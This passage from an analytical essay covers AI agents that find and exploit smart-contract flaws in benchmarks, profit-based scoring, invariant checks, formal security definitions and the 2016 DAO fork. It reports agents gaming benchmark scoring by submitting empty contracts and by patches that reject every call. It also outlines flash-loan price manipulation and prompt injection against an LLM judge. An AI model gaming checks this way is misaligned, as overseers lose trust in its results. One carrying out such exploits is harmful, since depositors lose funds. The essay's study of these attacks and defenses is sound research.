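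The success criterion affected how long the agent kept trying. Park and Gleason originally required a profit of $10,000. The agent sometimes concluded that it couldn't make that much and stopped, even when the real losses had exceeded $1 million. When they lowered the threshold to $100, it worked on the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. Some of its failures therefore came from poor profit estimates, not from an inability to write the exploit.

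### Tests on more contracts

In *SCONE-bench*, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They worked in research programs run by Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Together the models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) in simulation. This count is generous because each model had eight tries at each contract, and one success by any model was enough.

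The models might have read about many of these attacks during training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known weaknesses. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. Xiao and colleagues expected the cost to fall, because most of the money went to contracts where the agent found nothing.

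In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 smart-contract flaws that auditors had reported in contests. Agents must find the flaws, repair them, or exploit them on a local blockchain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% and repaired 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best at finding flaws, at 45.6%. EVMbench's creators concluded that agents struggle mainly with finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

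Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, disputed that conclusion. They pointed out that the exploitation score covers only a curated subset of 24 flaws. They collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late for the models to have seen them in training, and gave each one to five agents. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the agents had up to six hours for each. Most agents spent their time reading code without settling on a plan, and some gave up after several failed transactions. Yet in a separate test, Opus 4.6 correctly identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents on which it was graded.

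Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first check and leaving the harder work to human auditors. Zhou is affiliated with BlockSec, a security firm that may welcome this conclusion, but the result of each attempt depended on calculated profit, not opinion.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, assembled 541 past incidents from nine blockchains. Their tasks were to identify the type of flaw and the function that contained it, to write an exploit, and to repair the contract. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the best headline scores: 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. (The paper's tables disagree about an older model's patching score, which is 24.5% in one and 17.5% in another.)

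The agents did better at exploiting flaws than at finding them because Huang and colleagues told the agents writing exploits which type of flaw to use and where it was. Those agents also got partial credit for taking part of the money, while a detection answer had to match both the type of flaw and the function. Agents often labeled accounting errors as price manipulation, and the researchers admit that the boundary between the two is unclear.

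The strongest result comes from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks that became public after 1 January 2026, when the most recent models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight tries each and took a simulated $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Twelve cases is a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but it has published the cases and the testing software so that others can repeat the work.

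### Why the results differ

| Study | Cases for exploitation | What the agent had to work with | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 34 attacks from after the models' training | Source code, balances, and a million units of the chain's currency | 19, by three models together |
| EVMbench | 24 flaws from audit contests | Source code and a local chain without real market data | 72% |
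| Peng and colleagues | 22 attacks from 2026 | A copy of the real chain and no hints | 0 |
| a16z crypto | 20 price manipulations | The contract's address and the type of flaw | 2, or 14 with guidance |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 past attacks | The type and location of the flaw, and a tool that calculated profit | 43.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 attacks from 2026 | An updated version of Xiao and colleagues' setup | 12 |

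Some models were tested in more than one study, and their scores varied widely. Opus 4.6 scored 37.4% on exploitation in CyberChainBench and zero on Peng and colleagues' incidents. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3% in CyberChainBench but, without guidance, succeeded in only 2 of a16z crypto's 20 cases. The age of the model cannot explain either gap. The hints in CyberChainBench probably explain part of both gaps, but the studies also used different cases, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

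Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies because the cases stay the same. Guidance raised GPT-5.4's successes from 2 to 14. On EVMbench, hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Both results suggest that an expert working with an agent could do far more than the agent's score alone indicates.

Training data matters too, but its effect is harder to measure. About 36 of the 40 software projects in EVMbench date from before August 2025, so newer models may have read the auditors' reports on them. In CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on incidents from before 2025 and 20.9% on later ones. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. This pattern makes sense if the model remembered reports of the older attacks, since a report usually names the flaw but the model still has to write a working exploit.

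The real effect may be larger, because some of the incidents that Huang and colleagues treated as unseen may have been in the training data. They assumed that no model had seen anything from 2025 or later, but Cheng and colleagues put the latest training cutoff among their own models, which included Opus 4.7, at January 2026. On the other hand, a16z crypto's cases had all been public, and GPT-5.4 still failed at 18 of them without help.

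The sharpest conflict is between Peng and colleagues' result of 0 out of 110 and Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12, since both studies used attacks from 2026. Mythos Preview is a newer and stronger model, and newer models have tended to do better on the same cases. In CyberChainBench, for instance, Codex scored 17.5% with GPT-5.2 and 43.3% with GPT-5.4. But the setups also differed. Mythos Preview had eight tries at each contract. The agents in Peng and colleagues' study had to obtain the tokens they needed for an attack, while those in the original SCONE-bench started with ample funds. Since a weaker model took $20 million from the same 12 contracts, the setup probably explains some of the difference. Running Mythos Preview on Peng and colleagues' incidents would help show how much.

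### Profit as a test for an exploit

The scoring programs cannot compare an attack with a specification, because they do not have one. They calculate a profit instead. Let p be the money an agent gains from a sequence of transactions. Two kinds of scoring rule are common:

success if p exceeds a threshold θ

score = min(p / p_real, 1)

a16z crypto set θ to $100 in its experiment. Xiao and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 BNB on Binance's blockchain. Huang and colleagues used the second rule, where p_real is the original attacker's profit.

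An exploit, as defined earlier, is an outcome that the code permits (it is in T), that was not intended (it is outside I), and that takes value. Running the transactions proves that the code permits the outcome, and a profit is good evidence that the agent took value from someone. But neither rule tests whether the outcome was intended.

Arbitrage can therefore count as a success under a16z crypto's rule. In the earlier price-oracle example, the arbitrageur's $500 profit would qualify, even though the market maker's developers wanted that trade.

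Xiao and colleagues anticipated the problem and chose their threshold so that agents could not pass with "tiny arbitrages". Larger legitimate trades can still pass. If ether cost $3,000, the threshold would be $300, which is less than the $500 trade made. A much higher threshold would start to exclude real exploits, such as an attack that later took only about $1,000 through one of the two new flaws Xiao and colleagues found. It might also make agents give up too soon, as a16z crypto's did.

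The rule in CyberChainBench handles this case better. The median attacker in its collection made $49,000, so a $500 trade scored against that amount would earn about 1% of the credit. But Huang and colleagues say the collection ranges from "small arbitrage" worth hundreds of dollars to a $513 million attack. If some of the original cases were arbitrage, an agent could get full marks for repeating a legitimate trade.

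Scoring by profit also misses some of the damage bugs cause. The user who deleted Parity's library gained nothing, so he would have scored zero. Almost every case in CyberChainBench takes place within a single transaction, which leaves out slower schemes like the one at Mango Markets.

Even so, profit works fairly well as a measure in these experiments, because people had already judged intent when they chose the cases, so the scoring program did not have to. Contributors to DeFiHackLabs had listed the cases as attacks. Park and Gleason removed a few that were in the wrong category, and Huang and colleagues reviewed all 541 of theirs by hand, correcting 141 inconsistencies. If attackers are known to have robbed a contract, an agent that makes a large profit from it has probably found an exploit too.

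Nobody had made that judgment about the 2,849 contracts without known weaknesses, so when an agent reported a profit there, Xiao and colleagues had to work out what the developers had meant. One contract had a public function for estimating a user's rewards, and each call gave the caller extra tokens. The developers had forgotten to mark the function as read-only. Even without a written specification, it is clear that asking for an estimate should not earn tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for whomever a token's creator had named, but if the creator had named nobody, any caller could claim them. That could conceivably have been deliberate, though it would be a strange rule. The researchers wrote to the first contract's developers and got no reply, and they could find no way to contact the second's.

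Relying on human labels without running an attack leads to the opposite error. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and found at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. An auditor's label is evidence that an outcome would be unwanted, but only a successful attack proves that the code permits it.

The patching task in CyberChainBench comes closest to including intent in the score. In an early version, a repair only had to stop the original attack, and agents responded by making the vulnerable function reject every call, including legitimate ones. Huang and colleagues therefore also required that past legitimate transactions still go through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but met both requirements in only 1.1%.

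Those legitimate transactions are a small sample of I. They let a program check some of what users want from a contract without a written specification, but a repair can pass and still break a use that is missing from the sample. (The exploitation task had a loophole of its own during development. Agents could earn 30% of the credit for code that merely compiled, so they submitted empty contracts.)

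### AI in real attacks in 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that they had used AI. But according to Binance's later account, reported in Forbes' *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026), the attackers tricked an employee into installing infected software during a fake job interview, then used an internal AI tool to reach other engineers and gain access to the system that signs transactions.

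AI therefore played some part in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. But the attackers did not need a flaw in a smart contract, because they got the company's systems to approve the withdrawals, much as the Bybit thieves had done with Bybit's employees. Forbes also cites TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics firm, which counted $8.7 billion stolen in 325 incidents in 2026, so the Binance theft alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. Of 100 thefts that TRM has attributed to North Korea since 2022, only 13 exploited flaws in code, and those 13 brought in about 1% of the money.

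Evidence that attackers have used AI to exploit contracts is weaker. Balancer, a DeFi exchange, lost over $120 million in November 2025 to an exploit of a rounding error. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites the security firm Halborn as reporting signs that a language model assisted in the exploit. Even if one did, a person may have directed the attack and used the model only for help with the code. Another possible case is the flaw that let anyone claim trading fees, which a real attacker used four days after the AI agents had found it. Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker's discovery as independent but do not report how the attacker made it.

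AI use by people who report bugs is much better documented. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, describes its effect on bounty platforms, which arrange payments to researchers who find flaws. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Immunefi received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Several platforms say the surge began in February, when more capable models came out.

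These figures overstate the number of flaws found, because many of the new reports are invalid or duplicates. One software team now makes researchers destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each report they want considered for a bounty. Still, Ng reports that AI has helped people find more real flaws, and the same models are available to thieves. Immunefi's head of security told The National that AI has made weaknesses cheap to find, but people still fix them at human speed.

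None of these accounts identifies a contract exploit in 2026 that an AI agent found and carried out by itself. The simulations suggest that an agent could do this, at least against some contracts. An agent could also have done it without anyone noticing, because a blockchain records an attacker's transactions but not how the attacker devised them.

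## Whether a self-enforcing agreement can tell a bug from an intended outcome

In the experiments with AI agents, people decided which cases were exploits, and the scoring programs only measured profit. A smart contract depends on people in a similar way. It pays anyone who meets the conditions in its code, and an attacker meets them. This suggests a general argument about self-enforcing agreements:

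1. All that such an agreement does with a transaction is execute it.
2. Execution applies the same rules to every sequence in T, the set of sequences that the code permits, whatever anyone intended.
3. Calling an outcome a bug means comparing it with a standard of what should have happened, and execution does not supply that standard.

A self-enforcing agreement cannot tell a bug from an intended outcome by itself. To do so, it would have to complete the transactions that lead to intended outcomes and revert the rest.

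Sirer relied on the third step after the DAO exploit, when he argued on Hacking Distributed that nothing counts as a bug without a specification. Buterin's pair of identical games shows this more precisely. Any player could become the owner in both games, which was a mistake in Rubixi but intentional in the imagined copy. Ethereum's virtual machine calculates each new state from the old state and the transactions alone, so the same move has the same result in both games. As long as the two contracts contain the same code, no calculation from the code, the state and the transaction can classify the move as a bug in one game and as intended in the other.

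### Behavior and the standard for it

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people and machines. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both operations, so they cannot show which one she meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic is attacking the common-sense view that facts about what a speaker meant in the past determine the correct use of her words in the future.

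An adding machine's behavior doesn't settle which program it was meant to follow, because machines break down. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what it should under an eccentric enough program. Someone has to know which program the machine was supposed to follow before calling the stuck gear a fault.

The vault in the earlier reentrancy example is similar. All eleven of its payments were correct under one plausible rule, but ten were malfunctions under another.

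Kripke's solution was that a community's agreement gives words their correct use. Sultanescu and Verheggen (2019) object that this "sheds little light" on what makes correct and incorrect use possible (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*). Other philosophers reject the skepticism itself, arguing that a speaker tends to correct her own slips and that this tendency separates her mistakes from what she meant.

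Neither objection shows that a contract can tell a bug from an intended outcome. Sultanescu and Verheggen want a better explanation of the standard, and do not claim that behavior alone provides one. A contract also has no tendency to correct itself unless somebody writes one into the code. The argument about contracts also rests on a much weaker claim than the one Kripke's skeptic makes. It holds even if the developers' intentions are real and easy to discover by asking them, as long as execution does not take those intentions into account.

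Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, holds that a specification gives the conditions under which a program is correct. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Turner revised with Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero in 2025, describes Duncan's (2017) extension of this view, in which a program is also a specification for the machine that runs it. On this extended view, a machine that departs from its program malfunctions, just as a program that departs from its specification has a bug.

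Duncan's addition shows that a blockchain detects one kind of error. Validators recompute one another's results to check whether a machine ran the bytecode correctly, but no similar process checks whether the bytecode does what its developers wanted.

Turner's view faces a difficulty because auditors find bugs in contracts that have no specification, and almost everyone thought The DAO had a bug. His defenders could reply that programmers share unwritten specifications, such as "a withdrawal should reduce the balance". That broadens "specification" until it nearly means "intent", but the argument still holds, because an unwritten standard isn't in the contract either.

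### Writing the standard into the contract

Developers can write the missing standard into the code. They choose an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every transaction, and add a check that reverts any transaction that breaks it, so the transaction has no effect.

In the price-oracle example, the attacker used a $90,000 flash loan to raise the token's price from $1 to $100, borrowed $100,000 from the lending pool against 2,000 tokens, and sold the other 7,000 back for $87,500.

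Suppose the developers add a condition that caps each loan at half the collateral's value, using the average price over the past hour. The average stays near $1 during a flash-loan attack, so the 2,000 tokens secure a loan of only $1,000. The attacker then has $88,500 and owes $90,000. If he abandons the tokens, he must add $1,500 of his own money to repay the flash loan, or the transaction reverts.

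The new rule still permits a slower attack. An attacker with $90,000 of his own can buy the tokens, leave the price at $100 for a while, and borrow later. The table assumes that nobody else trades in the meantime.

| How long the price stays at $100 | Average over the hour | Loan against 2,000 tokens | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time (one transaction) | $1 | $1,000 | Loses $1,500 |
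| About 55 seconds | $2.50 | $2,500 | Breaks even |
| 6 minutes | $10.90 | $10,900 | Gains $8,400 |

Other people would normally rush to sell the attacker $1 tokens for up to $100, and he would lose much of his money to them. The slow attack is therefore far riskier than the original, but it could work where few people hold the token or can trade it quickly. Eisenberg's exploit of Mango Markets was a slow attack.

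The new rule fixes one flaw but introduces another, which people can exploit without manipulating the price. Suppose bad news cuts the token's price to 10 cents on every exchange. For the next few minutes the average remains close to $1, so anyone can buy 2,000 tokens for $200, borrow almost $1,000 against them, and never repay the loan. Under the old rule the pool would have lent only $100.

### How many past exploits such checks would have stopped

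Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, tested run-time checks on 27 Ethereum exploits from 2020 to 2022 that cost over $2 billion. They started from 23 templates that auditors, researchers and developers already recommended, such as a cap on how much a single call can withdraw. A program filled in the numbers from the first 70% of each contract's transaction history, and the team used the remaining 30% to count how many ordinary transactions the check would block by mistake.

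Two templates tied for the best result, each stopping 18 of the 27 attacks. One limited the gas available to a function call. An attacker who knew about that limit could have adjusted the gas and made a similar profit in 17 of the 18 cases. The other capped values that affect transfers, and an attacker could easily have adapted only 6 of the 18 attacks to get around it.

Combinations of rules did better still. One stopped 23 attacks but blocked an average of 3.99% of ordinary transactions, while another stopped 20 and blocked 0.28%. Both included a rule that certain functions accept calls only from users' accounts, not from other contracts, which makes it harder to use a service together with the rest of DeFi.

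These checks detect unusual transactions, which do not always involve bugs. The exploit of Harvest Finance, an investment service that lost $33.8 million in 2020, used 9.9 million units of gas, more than any earlier transaction on the contract. But another outlier, at 5.1 million, was the developers' transfer of funds to new contracts. The researchers also counted two blocked transactions as false alarms at first, then found on closer inspection that they involved huge losses and came from addresses that the website Etherscan had labeled as exploiters. The checks' result had not changed, and only people could reclassify the transactions.

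Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, wrote their checks by hand. Two researchers each spent up to eight hours on an attack, reading the victim's code and the reports that followed, and then wrote a check to stop it. All 28 checks in their collection worked, but the collection leaves out 25 other attacks for which they could not write a working check. They therefore succeeded in 28 of 53 cases, with the advantage of hindsight.

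They also reran 108,637 earlier transactions against the modified contracts, and 98.3% had the same effect as before. Two busy contracts raised that average by supplying 93% of the transactions. On the other contracts, the new conditions changed the result of about 19% of transactions. Some of these were attacks that the conditions rightly stopped, but most were not. The researchers classified 969 of the 1,526 affected transactions as coming from contracts where the condition was too strict for legitimate users.

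One of those contracts belonged to Inverse Finance, a lending service that lost $1.26 million to a price manipulation much like the one in the toy example. The added condition rejects any price more than 10% away from a reference value. It would have stopped the attack, but it also affected 41 of the 49 earlier transactions, which were ordinary price readings in a changing market.

At Nimbus, an exchange whose pools were supposed to follow the constant-product rule, a programming error let trades break the rule slightly. Enforcing the rule changed the result of 466 of the 862 earlier transactions. Bobadilla and colleagues describe the people who sent those 466 as ordinary traders, but class the trades as misuse because the design never allowed for them. The researchers chose that standard, and they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had gone by what most users did.

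Automatic tools saved people little of this work. Three programs for generating invariants together found only 2 of the 28 handwritten conditions. This may be partly because so many conditions are specific to one contract. Chen and colleagues collected 2,181 conditions from 63 audited projects and judged half of them to be specific to a single protocol.

### Proofs before deployment

Developers can sometimes prove in advance that no transaction will break a condition, instead of checking it during each transaction. A proof uses no gas and covers inputs that nobody has thought of. Buterin suggested proving, for example, that the participants in a contract can always get their money out if they all cooperate, or that a trader who sends one kind of token will either receive the amount she wants of the other kind or be able to get a full refund. He did not think any theorem could establish fairness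 in general.

The sets T, S and I show why. For a contract to permit only intended outcomes, two things are enough:

T ⊆ S (the code permits nothing outside the specification)

S ⊆ I (the specification allows nothing unintended)

Mathematicians can prove the first statement, since both sets have exact definitions. They could prove the second only if someone had fully written down I, and that document would be another specification. In the toy example, the developers could prove that no loan exceeds half the collateral's average value. The proof would be correct, but people could still borrow almost $1,000 against $200 of tokens after a crash.

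### Security without intent

Perhaps a definition of security can avoid intent. *Clockwork Finance* (2021), by Babel, Daian, Kelkar and Juels, measures how much money a new contract lets somebody extract. It considers a player, P, who can assemble the next block of transactions and may add transactions, leave out other people's, or change their order. The maximal extractable value, written MEV(P, s), is the most that P can add to her own balance in this way when the blockchain is in state s.

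Let s′ be the state after someone adds a new contract. The contract is ε-composable, which roughly means safe to add, if

MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) · MEV(P, s)

The tolerance ε limits how much the new contract may increase the extractable value. An ε of 0 allows no increase, and an ε of 0.1 allows an increase of up to 10%.

The definition gives the right answer for the original lending pool without relying on what its developers intended. Suppose P could extract nothing from the market maker alone. Once the pool is deployed, she can extract $97,500, so the pool fails the test for any ε.

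The method also works on real contracts. Using models of four DeFi services, including two versions of Uniswap, it found an average of $56 million a month in extractable value without anyone specifying which attack strategies to try. It can also prove an upper limit on what an attacker could take.

*A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) gives cases that the definition misclassifies. One is an airdrop, a contract that deliberately gives its tokens to anyone who asks. Adding an airdrop increases what P can extract, so it fails the test even though it works as its developers intended. If there was nothing to extract beforehand, it fails for every value of ε.

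A contract can also satisfy the definition even though an attacker can empty it. Suppose P can already make $100 somewhere on the chain. Someone adds a contract that holds $100, all of which P can take, but taking it destroys the existing opportunity. P can still make only $100, so the new contract satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

Adding a second market maker beside the first can create a price gap that P can exploit through arbitrage, so the addition may fail the test even though both contracts work as designed. *Clockwork Finance* explicitly counts arbitrage and attacks together. It also excludes attacks that bring no profit, so it would not count the deletion of Parity's library.

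Bartoletti and colleagues propose a different test. They compare the most an attacker can take from the new contract by using any contract on the chain with the most he can take by calling the new contract alone. The contract passes if the two amounts are equal. An airdrop passes because it gives away the same amount either way. The original lending pool fails because an attacker can take nothing by calling it at normal prices but can cost it $98,000 by also using the market maker.

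This is a clear improvement, but the test still passes a contract whose developers forgot to check who was withdrawing. Anyone can empty such a contract by calling it directly, so the two amounts are equal. Bartoletti and colleagues designed the test to find dangerous combinations of contracts, and it does that. It cannot find this bug because the code of a vault left open by mistake may be identical to the code of an airdrop. Any test based only on code, balances and possible profits must treat the two alike, as the virtual machine does.

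### A judge inside the contract

Some agreements are too vague to express as a formula. A self-enforcing contract can offer a prize for the prime factors of a large number, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Checking whether a website is informative and pleasant to look at is beyond such a contract, because defining those qualities mathematically would take far more work than building the site. An AI system that could judge them as well as a person would greatly extend what contracts can do, and might also recognize an exploit.

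Ethereum's virtual machine is much too limited to run a language model, so computers outside the blockchain would run it and report its answer through an oracle, perhaps with several operators voting in case one of them lied. The lending pool could then query the model about every large loan and lend only if the answer was yes.

Unlike a formula, such a judge could read the rules that the developers of Rubixi and of its copy had published, and reach different verdicts on two contracts with the same code. It could also notice that the tokens offered as collateral sold for $1 on every other exchange. Evidence of intent would become one of the contract's inputs, so the third step of the argument would no longer be quite true of the combined system.

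But the contract would treat the judge's answer as final. If the model approved a $100,000 loan against $2,000 of tokens, the pool would pay, and the payment would be in T. To call the approval a mistake, someone would need a standard other than the model's answer.

Attackers would also try to manipulate the judge, perhaps by hiding instructions to the model in the documents it reads or by supplying misleading evidence. Digital signatures would prove who sent the evidence, but not that it was true. Language models had a mixed record as monitors in Zhong and colleagues' tests, even though the cheating models were not specifically trying to fool a monitor.

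Even a rare error matters if attackers can keep trying. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one fraudulent loan in a thousand, each request costs $1, and a success brings in $100,000. An attacker would expect to spend about $1,000 per success. The pool could require a $500 deposit that the applicant loses if the judge refuses, which would raise the expected cost to about $500,000 and make the attack unprofitable. But if the model is public, the attacker can practice on a private copy for free and submit only the request that works. If the model is secret, depositors cannot examine the judge their money depends on and must trust whoever runs it.

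A safer design would let the judge refuse or delay a payment but never authorize one that the other checks forbid, so an attacker would have to get past both the judge and the other checks. A wrong approval would leave depositors no worse off than without a judge. A wrong refusal could trap an honest user's money, so someone would need the power to overrule it. On those terms, a language model could be a useful extra check but not the final authority on what counts as a bug.

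### The regress

Every reply so far adds a statement of what should happen, and that statement can be wrong, as Buterin warned about lists of fairness conditions. To prevent borrowing after a crash, the developers of the toy lending pool might value collateral at the lower of its average and current prices. That would work for new loans, but suppose they also use this value to decide when the pool can sell a borrower's collateral. An honest borrower owes $900 against 2,000 tokens. An attacker takes a flash loan of 10,000 tokens and sells them to the market maker, which pushes the price down to 25 cents. The pool now values the borrower's tokens at $500 and sells them to the attacker for that amount, even without the usual discount. He buys back the 10,000 tokens, repays the flash loan, and keeps $2,000 worth of tokens that cost him $500.

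Adding statements can still help. A check can be much shorter than the program it protects, and it may catch a mistake that its writer never thought of. Suppose the vault that paid out eleven times had ended each withdrawal by checking that it still held at least as much ether as the total of its depositors' recorded balances. After a second payment to the attacker, it would have held 90 ether and owed other people 100, so the extra withdrawal would have reverted. Someone who had never heard of reentrancy could have written that check.

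BeautyChain, a token that attackers exploited in 2018, is a real example. A function for paying several people at once multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The product, 2²⁵⁶, is one more than the largest number that fits, so it wrapped around to zero. The function concluded that he needed no tokens to make the payment, and credited each recipient with an enormous sum. Bobadilla and colleagues stopped this attack with one line that limits the amount, and all but one of 43,952 earlier transactions gave the same result as before. (The remaining one was inconclusive because the researchers could not reproduce the original.)

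The collection covers $1.07 billion in losses, but BeautyChain and a similar token account for about 97% of that. Both tokens' losses came from overflows that newer versions of Solidity revert automatically, so the total is weak evidence of the value of adding checks to a contract today.

The benefit also depends on how independent the check is. If developers make a serious mistake in one contract out of ten, and a separate check misses one mistake in five, one contract in fifty remains exposed. This calculation fails when the same misunderstanding affects both the contract and the check. A team that believes a market maker's current price is always what a token is worth will build that belief into both the lending rule and the check.

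A correct condition can fail to catch an attack if the programmer calculates one side of it from the payments it is supposed to check. Adding up thousands of balances after every withdrawal would use too much gas, so the vault's programmer would probably keep a running total of what it owes. Suppose she subtracts each payment from that total just before sending the money. During the attack, the total falls by 10 ether eleven times and reaches zero along with the vault's holdings. The check then compares zero with zero and passes, although the depositors' individual balances still add up to 100 ether.

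Developers cannot write a final rule that guarantees its own correctness, but they can reduce losses without one. They can stop adding rules when another would be no easier to trust than those they already have.

### How much of the argument stands

Developers can exclude any bug that they describe correctly, so the argument does not show that contracts can't be protected against exploits. Execution does not distinguish among the sequences in T, but developers' checks determine what those sequences can achieve. The standard for telling a bug from an intended outcome still has to come from outside the contract's execution. People supplied it when they wrote the invariants, chose which property to prove, and told a model what to look for.

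Even a perfect description of a transaction sometimes cannot show whether it was a theft or a rescue. In January 2022, attackers exploited a weakness in Anyswap, a service for moving assets between blockchains. A volunteer then used the same weakness to withdraw money from pools that the first attacker had not reached, which saved it from a second attacker. The condition that Bobadilla and colleagues wrote for this contract blocks the rescue along with the thefts, and they describe the two as "technically equivalent". They could tell them apart because Etherscan had labeled the rescuer's address.

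## Forks, validators, arbitrators and courts as judges of intent

Researchers can only label a transaction as a theft or a rescue, but others can act on it. A blockchain's participants can change its records, a committee can freeze an account, an arbitrator can refuse to release a deposit, and a court can order someone to pay.

| Who decides | What they go by | How the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
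| Everyone who runs the blockchain (a fork) | Whatever persuades them | They run software with different rules or records |
| Validators or a committee (a freeze) | Usually no written standard | They block an account's transactions or move its assets |
| The holders of a pause key | Their own view of what is an emergency | The contract reverts calls until they lift the pause |
| An arbitrator the parties chose | The agreement as the parties explained it | The arbitrator signs, or refuses to sign, the release of a deposit |
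| A court | The law, and evidence of what people knew, said and agreed | Officials act against people and property within their reach |

### The Ethereum fork of July 2016

The DAO attacker had to wait 27 days before he could take the ether out of his child DAO, which gave Ethereum's users time to intervene. Paying it out then required a vote in the child DAO, which took another two weeks.

Buterin announced the first plan, a soft fork, on the day of the attack. In a soft fork, miners agree to reject some transactions that the existing rules allow. Here they would refuse any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or of a child DAO. This would freeze the attacker's ether without reversing any transactions.

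A week later, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners could vote on the plan. Each block has a limit on the total gas its transactions may use, and miners can raise or lower this limit slightly from one block to the next. Miners who supported the freeze would lower the limit from 4.7 million. If it was 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, all miners with updated software would start the freeze. Miners who did nothing would count as voting against. The freeze would also have trapped people who had left The DAO honestly, because their child DAOs ran the same code as the attacker's. Szilágyi proposed exempting them in a later update.

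The soft fork never took effect. Sirer and two colleagues pointed out that a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it took ether from a child DAO, and then discard it without collecting a fee, so anyone could have swamped the network with long calculations for free. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the attacker's method to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs they controlled.

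That left a hard fork, which changes the rules in a way that older software rejects, so everyone has to choose a side. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the specification. At block 1,920,000, all the ether in The DAO and a list of related accounts would move to a new contract, where holders could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. In the earlier notation, Ethereum's virtual machine calculates each new state as S′ = Y(S, T), where T is a batch of transactions. For this one block the rule became

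S′ = Y(M(S), T)

where M moves the listed balances to the refund contract. The attacker's transactions stayed in the ledger, but M took away what he had gained from them, although he had signed nothing.

A poll called carbonvote decided whether Geth, the most widely used client program, would fork by default. Each ether counted as one vote. According to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, 87% of the vote favored the fork, but only about a twentieth of all ether took part. The fork went ahead on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Volunteers, not the attacker, had held most of that ether.

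### Arguments for and against the fork

An article in Vice, published soon after the exploit, described the dispute as a conflict between what the code was meant to do and how it was written. It argued for intervening because a blockchain depends on the people who run it, and they cannot hand their responsibility to a program. If no central authority can correct an injustice, the duty falls on them. The article described immutability as a way to let strangers cooperate without a central authority, and said people had begun to treat it as an end in itself.

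The opponents kept running the original chain and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they admitted that rescuing the investors "felt right" at first. But Ethereum had advertised applications that run exactly as programmed, without third-party interference. The fork had also made one person's ether worth less than everyone else's because other people disapproved of how he got it. They asked who could say what is right and wrong in a worldwide community with different laws and beliefs.

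That question is less troubling for The DAO than it sounds, because almost nobody thought a holder should collect the same share many times. The complaint about the vote is stronger. The declaration calls carbonvote unrepresentative and says the organizers had described it as unofficial until the day before they relied on it. The rich had more votes, few people took part, and those who did could vote for their own refund. But the poll only set a default. Anyone could refuse the fork by running different software, and some did, as the survival of Ethereum Classic shows.

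Everyone who had owned ether before the fork owned the same amount on both chains after it. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, wrote that the Ethereum Foundation would devote its resources to the forked chain but was not opposed to others. He also warned about replay attacks. A transaction signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so someone who sold coins on Ethereum Classic could lose ether on Ethereum to anyone who copied the transaction across.

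The same withdrawals still have opposite outcomes on the two chains. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of a formal specification of the protocol, says that the fork "recovers the stolen funds". The withdrawals stand on Ethereum Classic, whose declaration mentions only an "alleged attacker".

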